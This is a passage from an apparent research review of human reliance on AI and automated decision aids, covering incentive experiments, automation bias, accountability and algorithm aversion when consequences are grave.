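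Each participant in the 2025 version judged 24 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, giving a first answer before seeing the advice. A right answer always earned 50 cents. For eight of the reviews this was the only incentive, for another eight a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, and for the remaining eight participants had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. The advice was right for half of the reviews. About a third of participants saw it without an explanation, a third saw highlighted words that the system associated with genuine or fake reviews, and a third saw a reason written by ChatGPT. The threat of losing 80 cents had different effects in the three groups:

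| Explanation | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Fell by 6% |
| Highlighted words | Rose | No change |
| Reason written by ChatGPT | Fell by 5% | Fell by 8% |

In Haduong and Smith's regression models, neither the threatened loss nor the time limit reliably predicted either ratio. They describe the effect of pressure on appropriate reliance as mostly negative, but the safest conclusion is that the threat of a loss made no clear difference.

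The figures are unstable because they rest on few cases. Each participant saw four wrong pieces of advice under each type of pressure. People judge these reviews correctly only about 55% of the time, so their first answer would have been right in about two of the four. With about 100 people in each explanation group, relative self-reliance in each group is based on roughly 220 cases for each type of pressure. If people keep their right answers about 70% of the time and the cases are independent, the difference between two such figures has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. Chance alone could fairly easily produce a change of 6 or 8 points, so it is not surprising if the direction of the result varies from one sample or analysis to another.

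Participants also had little to gain from extra effort on this task. Their own judgment was barely better than chance, and copying the advice on these 24 reviews was no better than chance. Some participants looked for typing errors or specific details about the hotel, and several admitted to guessing. In Camerer and Hogarth's terms, they could supply more labour (effort) but lacked the capital (skill) to make it productive.

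ChatGPT's explanations may even have made extra attention harmful. The researchers asked ChatGPT to justify whichever verdict the system had reached, so it gave reasons for wrong verdicts as well as right ones. Haduong and Smith suspect that the threat of a loss made people more sceptical of these generic reasons. Scepticism would explain why participants accepted less of the right advice, but not why they also rejected less of the wrong advice.

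### Why the results differ

The table below compares these experiments with the maze experiment. The cost of an error is the difference in pay between a right answer and a wrong one.

| Experiment | Task | Advice that was right | Cost of an error, lower and higher stakes | Participants | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Mazes | About 80% | 1 cent, 50 cents | 114 | Less overreliance |
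| Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 2–4 | Film details | About 11% | Nothing, 20 cents | 812 to 853 per study | Fewer requests for advice, more right answers |
| Shaw and Nave | Puzzles | About 50% | Nothing, 20 cents and a lottery entry | 450 | More rejection of wrong advice |
| Johnson | Diagnosing creatures | 70% | Up to 25p, up to 75p | 52 | More overreliance |
| Haduong and Smith | Hotel reviews | 50% | 50 cents, $1.30 | 302 | No reliable change |

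The accuracy of the advice does not explain the split. Higher stakes reduced overreliance on a maze system that was right about 80% of the time but increased it on a diagnostic system that was right 70% of the time. The advice was right half the time for both the puzzles and the hotel reviews, yet only the puzzle solvers clearly improved. Accuracy matters more for whether a change in reliance helps or hurts. The paid participants in Arkes, Dawes and Christensen's study lost some accuracy by abandoning a good formula, whereas people who abandoned the advice on the film questions did better.

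Whether people request the advice or see it automatically also seems to make little difference. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in Studies 2 and 3 of the film experiments, where people had to ask for advice, and in Study 4, where they did not. Making people commit to a first answer could matter more. In the accept-check-ignore model, higher stakes can increase reliance when keeping one's own answer is the easy option, as it was for Haduong and Smith's participants, who had just given an answer when the advice appeared. But the model predicts that higher stakes would make them accept more right advice, and this happened only in the group that saw highlighted words. The model also can't explain Johnson's result this way. Those participants had given their first answers in an earlier round and saw the advice together with the image, so accepting it was the easy option, as it was for the people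 solving mazes.

Whether people can check the advice is a better explanation. A person can see that a path crosses a wall or check the price of a ball with a sum, but has no dependable way to tell whether a stranger stayed at a hotel. Johnson's images fall in between, because participants had a list of symptoms but had to recognise them on creatures in varying positions. The film questions fit less well, since someone who does not remember the turtle cannot work out its colour. But participants could benefit from doubting the advice without finding the right answer, because they could say "I don't know", an option that none of the other experiments in the table rewarded.

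Changing what the AI system displays can make checking easier without any change in pay. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. They relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when it displayed only search results and quotations from the sources it had found. On the sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, this evidence helped people when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

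High stakes may help more in such a setting, because they give people a reason to check the advice against the quotations. But the benefit may not last. Jain and colleagues found that once people had become better at the task through practice, even the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the more leading kinds of help reduced it.

Feedback probably explains why the puzzle experiment had such a large effect, but people can improve without it. Marcoccia and colleagues describe no feedback in their procedure, and payment still raised accuracy. Haduong and Smith gave no feedback after two practice reviews, to keep participants' trust in the system steady. Johnson gave feedback only during practice. Without feedback, a participant who wrongly believes that a system is reliable can keep that belief for the whole experiment, and so has little reason to check the system even when the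 stakes rise.

The strongest evidence that higher stakes increase overreliance is a borderline difference in a study of 52 people, while the film experiments found the opposite in three samples of more than 800. The larger studies deserve more weight on whether payment can reduce reliance at all. They cannot show that Johnson's result is wrong, because their tasks gave people less reason to think the system was more capable than they were.

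The effect of the payment's size is harder to assess. Overreliance did not fall most where the most money was at stake. The film experiments put 20 cents at stake on each answer and the hotel review experiment $1.30, but only the film experiments found a clear change. The results instead varied with the comparison group's pay. Payment reduced reliance on wrong advice when the comparison group received nothing or a single cent, but not when that group already had a substantial bonus, as in the experiments by Johnson and by Haduong and Smith. The study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen also fits this pattern, because the people who kept using the formula were unpaid.

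The pattern would make sense if a modest payment were enough to get people to do all the checking they can. Haduong and Smith guaranteed their participants $20 an hour. At that rate, the basic bonus of 50 cents was worth 90 seconds of their time, but they spent only about 30 seconds on a review. If they stopped because they had run out of things to look for, a further 80 cents could have made them reread the review without helping them work out who wrote it.

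This explanation comes from comparing a few experiments after the fact, and the experiments that started from little or no pay also tended to use advice that was easier to check or safer to reject. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to offer several payments, such as nothing, 20 cents and $2, for the same questions with the same advice. If people are limited by how well they can check the advice, raising the payment from 20 cents to $2 should reduce overreliance on advice about mazes too large to take in at a glance, but not on advice about hotel reviews.

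## Accountability and vigilance when people supervise automated aids

Participants in the payment experiments judged a few dozen items at most, and at least about a fifth of the advice they saw was wrong. A pilot or radiologist may work for years with an automated aid that is almost always right. Nobody pays them for each correct answer, but they may have to justify a decision to an employer, a patient or a court. The payment experiments cannot show whether having to justify decisions makes people check an aid more carefully, or whether anyone can keep checking when the aid is almost never wrong.

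### Two kinds of error

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that people make with automated aids. A *commission error* is following an aid's instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it, as when a driver follows a satnav's directions into a closed road. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a driver reverses into a post because the parking sensor did not sound.

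Skitka attributes both errors to automation bias, which means using an aid's output instead of searching for information oneself. A related term, *complacency*, means not watching an aid closely enough because it usually works. Commission errors are a form of overreliance, which the payment experiments also measured. Those experiments could not produce omission errors because the AI system always gave an answer.

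Skitka had 80 students fly eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another 6. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same 6. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

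On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students with the aid responded correctly to 83, compared with 72 for students without it. Over all 100 events, students with the aid got about five more right, so removing it would have prevented these errors but made overall performance worse.

The students thought 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions. It is unclear whether they were saving effort. They reported trying as hard as the students without the aid, and they followed the moving target no better. But the questions about effort asked how hard they had tried to improve, so their answers might not reflect that they were glancing at the gauges less often.

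Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Their participants diagnosed faults in a simulated control system with an aid that gave several correct diagnoses, then either a wrong one or none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice. But people who expect a diagnosis can see when none appears, so this result does not make omission errors less serious. Skitka's students could not notice missing advice in this way, because their aid also gave no message when nothing was wrong.

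### How attention moves away from a reliable aid

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey review experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), and offer one explanation for both. People with several things to do pay less attention to the task that an aid is handling. Because the aid is usually right, nothing goes wrong, so they learn that it is safe to check even less often. Noticing a failure would correct this, but they become less likely to notice one as they check less.

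An experiment that Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993 shows how noticing an automated system's failures depends on workload. Participants did two tasks by hand while an automated system corrected engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. If the system's reliability stayed constant, they noticed about a third of its failures. If it alternated between high and low, they noticed about 82%. When watching the system was their only task, they noticed nearly all of them. They were able to detect the failures, but they watched the system less closely when they had other work and its reliability was constant.

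According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency also affects experts, and simple practice does not cure it. A second person may not help either. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in another simulation that two-person crews made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. Teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object that complacency often seems to explain such errors when the real cause is a difficult decision under uncertainty. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a faint shadow is cancer, and uses an aid that flags 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless shadows. Out of 100 such shadows, the aid leaves 2 of the 20 cancers and 72 of the 80 harmless shadows unflagged. The chance that an unflagged shadow is cancer is therefore 2 in 74, or about 3%. A radiologist who dismisses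 it will sometimes miss a cancer, but may have looked closely and made reasonable use of the aid.

### Checking for rare errors

Suppose that an aid makes one error in 200 cases and that checking a case takes two minutes. Someone who checks every case and catches every error spends 200 × 2 = 400 minutes for each error they find, almost a full working day. If their time costs £30 an hour, each check costs £1, and checking is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than £200.

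An error in medicine or aviation can easily do enough harm to justify the checks. But the people doing them get almost no sign that they are useful. If 0.5% of cases contain an error, someone who checks 50 cases a week has a 78% chance (0.995^50) of finding nothing in a given week, even if they never overlook an error. Every check takes time and attention, but they catch an error perhaps once a month. Their attention may drift even if they know that a mistake could kill someone.

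People are also worse at finding things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If a checker misses 30% of an aid's errors, the time spent checking in the example rises from 400 to 571 minutes per error found.

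Time spent checking the aid has to come from other work. A radiologist who checks 60 cases a day at two minutes each spends two hours that might otherwise go to difficult scans or talking to other doctors. If those tasks matter just as much, the importance of the work is no reason to spend more of the day checking the aid. High stakes can increase checking when they make an error by the aid more harmful than other mistakes, but not when they make all of the person's tasks equally more important.

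Frequent warnings can cause the opposite problem, underreliance, because people get used to them and stop paying attention. Heleen van der Sijs, Jos Aarts and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably unnecessary, but a doctor who routinely dismisses them may also dismiss an important one. This can happen on the same ward where staff trust another aid too much. Reminders to check an AI system's answers could lose their effect in the same way.

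### What people have to answer for

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability counteracts this drift of attention. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an imperfect aid. The researchers held some accountable for their overall performance, others for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for their speed or for how well they followed the target. They did not hold a comparison group accountable.

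Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy checked the aid's instructions more often and made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or for following the target did not have these benefits. Someone who must explain how well they followed the target has good reason to watch it instead of the gauges.

The researchers varied accountability while keeping the task and the aid the same, so the experiment is good evidence that one kind of stakes can reduce overreliance. It also supports the effort explanation, since students with more reason to check checked more. But checking was easy because they had other reliable instruments. Like the maze experiments, this one does not show what people do when they have no reliable way to tell whether the advice is right.

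*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller test in which 52 students did a visual search task that simulated identifying people in combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. This suggests that accountability reduced the harm from the less reliable aid. However, each combination of aid and accountability had only 13 students on average, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

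### Who is asking, and when

Most research on accountability does not involve machines. In *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), Philip Tetlock, Skitka and Richard Boettger describe three ways people cope with being accountable. People who know their audience's view and have not yet committed themselves move towards it, which takes little effort. People who do not know the audience's view consider the question from several sides and try to anticipate objections. People who have already committed themselves spend most of their effort defending their position.

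Accountability can therefore encourage a cognitive miser to think less. Suppose a hospital's managers often praise its new diagnostic system. A doctor who has to explain her decisions to them can save herself trouble by agreeing with the system. If she answers instead to a department head who distrusts it, she can save herself trouble by ignoring it. She has more reason to examine the case if she must explain her decision to a colleague whose opinion of the system she does not know.

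It also matters when people learn that they will have to justify their final answer. In the judge-advisor procedure, people who learn this only after giving their first answer may look for reasons to keep that answer. They would think hard, but would follow both wrong and right advice less often, like person B in the hotel review example.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or makes bias worse. They concluded that accountability is most likely to promote careful, self-critical thought when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reach a decision. In an interview with Government Executive (2017),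 Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

Accountability can also make people worse at judging evidence. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites experiments in which accountability made people more easily distracted by uninformative details, more susceptible to plausible but faulty reasoning, and more likely to persist with a failing plan. The first two effects could be a problem when wrong AI advice comes with a detailed, plausible explanation.

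An organisation also has to decide whether to judge people by their results or by how they reached their decisions. Tetlock and Mellers explain that judging intelligence analysts only by results can encourage them to play safe by agreeing with everyone else, while judging them only by their methods can lead them to follow those methods as a ritual to satisfy their superiors.

Accountability for results was a useful incentive in a ten-month forecasting tournament that randomly assigned more than a thousand participants to different forms of accountability. Participants held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts were more accurate than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But results are much weaker evidence of how well someone supervises an aid that errs on average once in 200 cases, because a person who never checks anything still has a 37% chance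 of getting through 200 cases without a mistake. An employer who wants to know whether people are checking has to look at how they work or insert deliberate errors as a test. A ticked box marked "reviewed" is not enough, because people can tick it without doing the review.

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue that managers who answer to an outside party may rely more on an algorithm because they expect that party to value its objectivity. If the party knows that the algorithm sometimes errs, the managers may expect criticism for using it. Neither expectation depends on whether the advice is right in a particular case. In their 2023 study, Gazit, Arazy and Hertz also link the use of advice to responsibility, since people may want an adviser to share the blame, whether or not the advice saves them effort.

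### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Students lose nothing when a simulated aircraft gets into trouble, so they may be less careful than people whose work has real consequences. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran experiments with students and human resources employees. Participants received advice that was right 75% of the time and decided which of 16 applicants met the requirements for a management job.

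In the first pair of experiments, the human resources employees judged 68.2% of applicants correctly without advice, 71.4% with right advice and 55.9% with wrong advice. The students' figures were almost the same, at 68.2%, 72.7% and 57.6%, so professional hiring experience did not seem to protect people from wrong advice. The advice came from either an AI system or a supposed colleague, and performance differed little between the two sources. Participants who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as those who followed right advice rated theirs, so they had apparently not noticed anything wrong.

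The time limit may have been part of the cause, since the students in the first experiment and the employees who repeated it had at most 45 seconds for each two-page résumé. But Cecil and colleagues later ran two experiments that differed only in their time limits, and participants given wrong advice were right 61.1% of the time in one and 62.1% in the other. The applicants were also fictional, so even the professionals could not harm anyone with a mistake.

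In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When they were wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced. Experience helped, although the most experienced group had only five people and still got more than half of these cases wrong.

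Physicians who use language models are also vulnerable to automation bias. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They worked on six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. This group averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning over all six cases, compared with 85% for the group whose advice had no deliberate errors.

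Emely Rosbach and colleagues found a much smaller effect among 28 pathology experts in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025). The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct first estimate for wrong advice in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make them move further towards bad advice when they followed it. The 7% figure may be low because the experts made their own estimates before seeing the advice, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion with the image.

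These studies show that professionals in important fields can follow wrong advice, but they don't measure the effect of high stakes, because all participants in each study faced the same stakes. If mammograms mattered less, the radiologists might have followed more wrong suggestions, or just as many. The stakes in the study were also lower than in their daily work, because no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

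Two experiments with professionals did vary accountability:

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers varied | Effect of more accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues (1998) | Airline pilots | Whether pilots were accountable for how they used the automation | No significant change in performance |
| Bernstein and colleagues (2023) | Six radiologists | Whether the AI system's results would be saved | More false alarms when the AI system was wrong |

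In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly a simulator in which automated systems sometimes failed. Instructions that made pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, although similar instructions worked with students two years later. The instructions may have added little for pilots who already felt responsible. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. However, this was only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to report feeling accountable. Some pilots remembered seeing evidence that supported a false warning when there was no such evidence, so asking people afterwards whether they checked may not reveal what they did.

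Michael Bernstein, Michael Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists decide whether 90 chest X-rays showed something that needed a further scan. Each radiologist read all the X-rays several times, once without AI results and later with results that were wrong in 12 cases. In the eight cases where the AI wrongly called for a scan, the radiologists made the same mistake 51.4% of the time without AI results. This rose to 80.5% with AI results they believed would not be saved, and to 86.0% with results they believed would be saved.

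A saved result would let someone see later that the radiologist had overruled the AI system, which might have made agreeing seem safer. That would fit Tetlock's account of people who adopt a view they expect their audience to accept. But six radiologists reading eight cases each produced only 48 readings, so the difference between 80.5% and 86.0% is about three readings.

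## Algorithm aversion when the consequences are grave

People sometimes reject an AI system's advice because it comes from a machine, regardless of what the advice is. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. It complicates the effort explanation, because people who reject more AI advice when the stakes are high may only feel that serious matters belong with a human, without thinking any harder. Someone who checks carefully rejects mostly wrong advice, whereas someone who distrusts the source also rejects correct advice, as person B does in the hotel review example.

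### Aversion and appreciation

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which simple formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and parole violations better than human experts did. Many experts did not believe him. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey proposed that people resist algorithms partly because they lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. A driver who picks a slow detour forgives the mistake, but may stop using a satnav that picks the same one.

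In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Before the paid part of the study, some participants saw the model's accuracy over 15 predictions, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction that came close enough. Across the five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it predict more accurately than the human.

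Other researchers often cite this work as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that its participants chose the model more often than the human when they had not seen anyone's results. In their own experiments, people received identical advice under different labels. In one, 202 people estimated someone's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" and could then revise their estimate. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had processed their guesses.

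| What people estimated | Weight of advice, "other people" | Weight of advice, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's place in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How attractive one stranger would find another | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and colleagues called this preference *algorithm appreciation*. The 119 researchers who saw the materials for the experiment on attraction predicted, on average, that people would instead give the algorithm less weight. But the preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

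The two sets of experiments are compatible, because people may start out willing to use an algorithm and then abandon it when they see it fail or when the alternative is their own judgment. Neither set shows what happens when a mistake could do serious harm, since misjudging a song's chart position by a few places harms nobody.

### What counts as aversion

Researchers define algorithm aversion both loosely and strictly. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* quotes a loose definition by Mahmud and colleagues, which covers any neglect of an algorithm's decisions, conscious or not, in favour of one's own or someone else's. Filiz and colleagues defend a strict definition, under which people are averse only if they reject an algorithm that they know is more likely to succeed.

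A patient who prefers a doctor to an app, but does not know how accurate either is, shows algorithm aversion only in the loose sense. The preference may be sensible, because the doctor may well be better. If the patient knows that the app is right more often and still chooses the doctor, a wrong diagnosis becomes more likely. Experiments can detect this stricter form of aversion only if they tell or show participants that the algorithm is better.

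*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools 163 studies with 82,078 participants and finds that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and that the task does not need to be tailored to an individual. The preference for AI averages 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions hold, and the preference for humans averages 0.50 standard deviations when either fails. A summary by MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting as cases where people prefer AI.

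The two conditions leave much of the variation between studies unexplained. In one analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the average preference for AI was 0.20 when both conditions held, but the researchers expected 80% of new studies to find a preference between −0.26 and 0.66. A new study could therefore easily find aversion where the theory predicts appreciation. The other tested factors listed in the supplement include whether the AI was a robot and whether the study measured behaviour or attitudes, but not how serious the consequences were.

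Two other syntheses suggest that aversion is mild and declining. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) reports an average preference for humans of 0.21 standard deviations among 76,142 participants, and almost no preference in the most recent years. *From Tools to Agents*, which pools results from more than 119,000 people, also finds a small, shrinking reluctance to accept AI. However, *Not all AI is created equal* reports more negative responses in transport and public safety than in business and management. This might be because mistakes in transport can kill. But AI in that field may also more often be a vehicle or a robot, and people responded worse to robots than to plain algorithms. Isolating the effect of grave consequences requires an experiment that varies only how grave they are.

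### Experiments on grave and trivial decisions

The 2023 experiment by Filiz and colleagues used the strict definition. Each of 143 students in Germany played a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm or human experts would carry out a service. The students were told that the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the experts 60%. They drew from a pack of ten cards to determine whether the service succeeded. They received €2 for taking part and a €4 bonus if it did. The average bonus was therefore €2.80 for choosing the algorithm and €2.40 for choosing the experts.

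Each student saw one of six services and first rated how serious the decision was, from 0 to 10:

| Service | Group | Average rating of seriousness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | Grave | 9.42 |
| Driving passengers | Grave | 8.88 |
| Assessing criminal case files | Grave | 8.68 |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | Trivial | 7.87 |
| Matching people for dates | Trivial | 6.33 |
| Forecasting the weather | Trivial | 5.52 |

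In the trivial group, 70.8% chose the algorithm, compared with 50.7% in the grave group (p = 0.014). Each extra point on the seriousness scale was associated with a 3.9 percentage point drop in the chance of choosing the algorithm, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 7.3 points. Filiz and colleagues had instead expected people to choose the algorithm more often when decisions were important, because they would put in more effort and notice that 70% is more than 60%.

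They call the result the tragedy of algorithm aversion, because people rejected the better option most often where mistakes could do the most harm. The harm in this experiment was modest. If 49.3% of people choose the experts, who have a 60% chance of success, and the rest choose the algorithm, which has a 70% chance, they succeed 65.1% of the time on average, compared with 67.1% in the trivial group. With a larger gap between the algorithm and the experts, the same preference would lower the success rate more.

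The six services differ in much more than gravity. People check computer-generated weather forecasts every day, while few have had a computer assess a criminal case. A 70% success rate for a driving service also sounds alarming, and participants may not have known what to make of it. Filiz and colleagues tried all ten ways of splitting the six services into two groups of three, including by how familiar the task was and how much it needed human skills such as empathy. Splitting by gravity gave the clearest difference, followed by how common automation already is in the field, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). With only 22 to 25 people per service, these comparisons cannot separate factors that overlap this much.

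In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) removed this problem by using a single scenario. They asked 150 students to imagine helping to manage a large company that needed outside advice on a complex decision. A highly respected consultant succeeded in 60 out of 100 such cases and a specialised computer program in 70. Half of the students read that success or failure would barely change the company's turnover and profit, while the other half read that failure would reduce them dramatically and threaten the company's existence. Every student earned €1 if the decision succeeded and nothing if it failed, so choosing the consultant over the program cost them an average of 10 cents in both groups.

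The consultant was more popular when the company's survival was at stake:

| Students | Chose the consultant, minor consequences | Chose the consultant, serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 13 of 75 (17.3%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) |
| 99 business students | 6 of 52 (11.5%) | 17 of 47 (36.2%) |
| 51 other students | 7 of 23 (30.4%) | 6 of 28 (21.4%) |

The difference for all students narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), though Filiz and colleagues call it significant at the 10% level. Their data are compatible with anything from no difference to one of about 27 percentage points. They put more weight on the result for business students (p = 0.008) and suggest that these students may have been more familiar with business decisions. But when the business students are subtracted from the total, the other students leaned slightly the other way. That reversal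 is based on 13 people choosing the consultant and could easily be chance. Still, the overall effect comes entirely from the business students, and a larger experiment would be needed to show whether it is general.

Together, the two experiments make it more likely than not that describing grave consequences turns some people away from a better algorithm. The first found a clear difference, but its design was confounded. The second avoided the confounding but found only a borderline difference.

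### Why saving effort does not explain the result

Filiz and colleagues found that people relied less on the algorithm when the stakes were high, which the effort explanation seems to predict. But that explanation holds only if people relied less on the algorithm because they were thinking harder.

Thinking harder could do little to help participants in these experiments. They chose between two advisers without seeing any advice they could check, and selecting either one took the same effort. The only useful thinking was comparing the program's 70% with the consultant's 60%, which takes a moment and favours the program. Someone who thought further might imagine 100 companies in the same position. Of these, 30 would fail with the program and 40 with the consultant, so the case for the program gets stronger as failure becomes more serious.

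A cognitive miser might still choose the consultant by using a shortcut such as "trust the experienced professional". This could explain why 17% of students chose the consultant when little was at stake, but not why more did so when the stakes rose, because people who think harder should rely on shortcuts less.

Alternatively, the students in the serious group may not have thought harder. They had no more money to gain than the others, and the company did not exist. Filiz and colleagues report no decision times for the 2026 experiment, so its results neither support nor undermine the claim that high stakes increase effort. They show that describing consequences as grave can reduce reliance on an algorithm in some other way.

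Low pay may also have made it easier for students to choose on principle, since expressing the view that humans should decide a company's fate cost them an average of 10 cents. Filiz and colleagues, discussing their 2023 experiment, doubted that raising the payment from €4 to €8 would change much, but they did not test this. If the preference for humans fell sharply when it cost €10 instead of 10 cents, it would look more like a statement of principle than a belief about who would do better.

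### Blame and responsibility

People may prefer a human adviser because they expect less blame if the decision fails, even if they do not think the human is more accurate. A manager who fails after following a respected consultant can say that anyone would have done the same, while one who followed a computer program may look reckless, even if the program had the better record. More serious failures bring more blame, so this explanation fits the 2026 experiment well.

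Promberger and Baron (2006) found that people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation about an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. How responsible they expected to feel partly explained the difference. Research on accountability also suggests that people sometimes choose the option they can defend over the one most likely to be right.

But the students in the Filiz experiments did not have to defend their choice to anyone. If blame influenced them, they must have imagined it or carried over a habit from situations in which others judge them. A direct test would be to give all participants the same grave scenario, but tell some that a board will review their choice and others that nobody will see it. If fear of blame is the cause, the preference for the consultant should be stronger in the first group, and it should disappear if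 participants know that the board approves of the program.

People deciding for others may also feel differently from people who have to live with the result. Filiz and colleagues report that Utz, Wolfers and Göritz compared these two perspectives in three scenarios. The perspective significantly affected the choice between human and algorithm in only one of them, which was about distributing ventilators among Covid-19 patients. This suggests that responsibility for others matters in some grave decisions, but it would be hard to base a general explanation on such a mixed result.

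### The belief that algorithms miss what is unique

Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge argued in 2019 that people resist medical AI because they think it will overlook what is special about their case, a concern they called *uniqueness neglect*. They also found that people preferred a human healthcare provider in both low-stakes and high-stakes medical situations, and that the preference was stronger when the stakes were high. Someone with a tumour may object to a machine treating them as an average patient, even if they would be happy with that for a cold.

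Meehl gave the best-known example of how a formula can miss a relevant fact. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will ignore the prediction. People may think that their own case, or any important case, is full of facts like this that a formula would miss.

This concern is reasonable when nobody knows the algorithm's record. A known record already includes the unusual cases. If the program succeeds in 70 out of 100 complex decisions, some of its 30 failures may be cases in which it overlooked something unusual, but the consultant fails 40 times. A person would need a specific reason to think that their case is one the program gets wrong and the consultant gets right.

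Other research supports the general belief. The pooled studies in *AI aversion or appreciation?* show that people favour humans when a task seems to need personal treatment. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports that professional investors thought AI could make good use of explicit knowledge, such as figures in a business plan, but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Baines and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred a human expert to AI for financial advice, and even more so for healthcare.

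Uniqueness neglect can therefore explain much of the reluctance to use AI in medicine, and perhaps some of the difference between MRI scans and weather forecasts in the 2023 experiment. It explains the 2026 experiment less well, because the decision was equally complex and unusual in both versions. People would have to worry more about the same chance of an oversight when the consequences were grave. This is possible, since people might look for exceptions only when a lot depends on finding them, but nobody asked the students whether they did so.

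### Tasks that seem subjective

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem to depend on opinion or intuition than for tasks that seem to depend on measurable facts. Grave decisions, such as how severely to treat an offender, often involve moral judgment, so they may seem more subjective.

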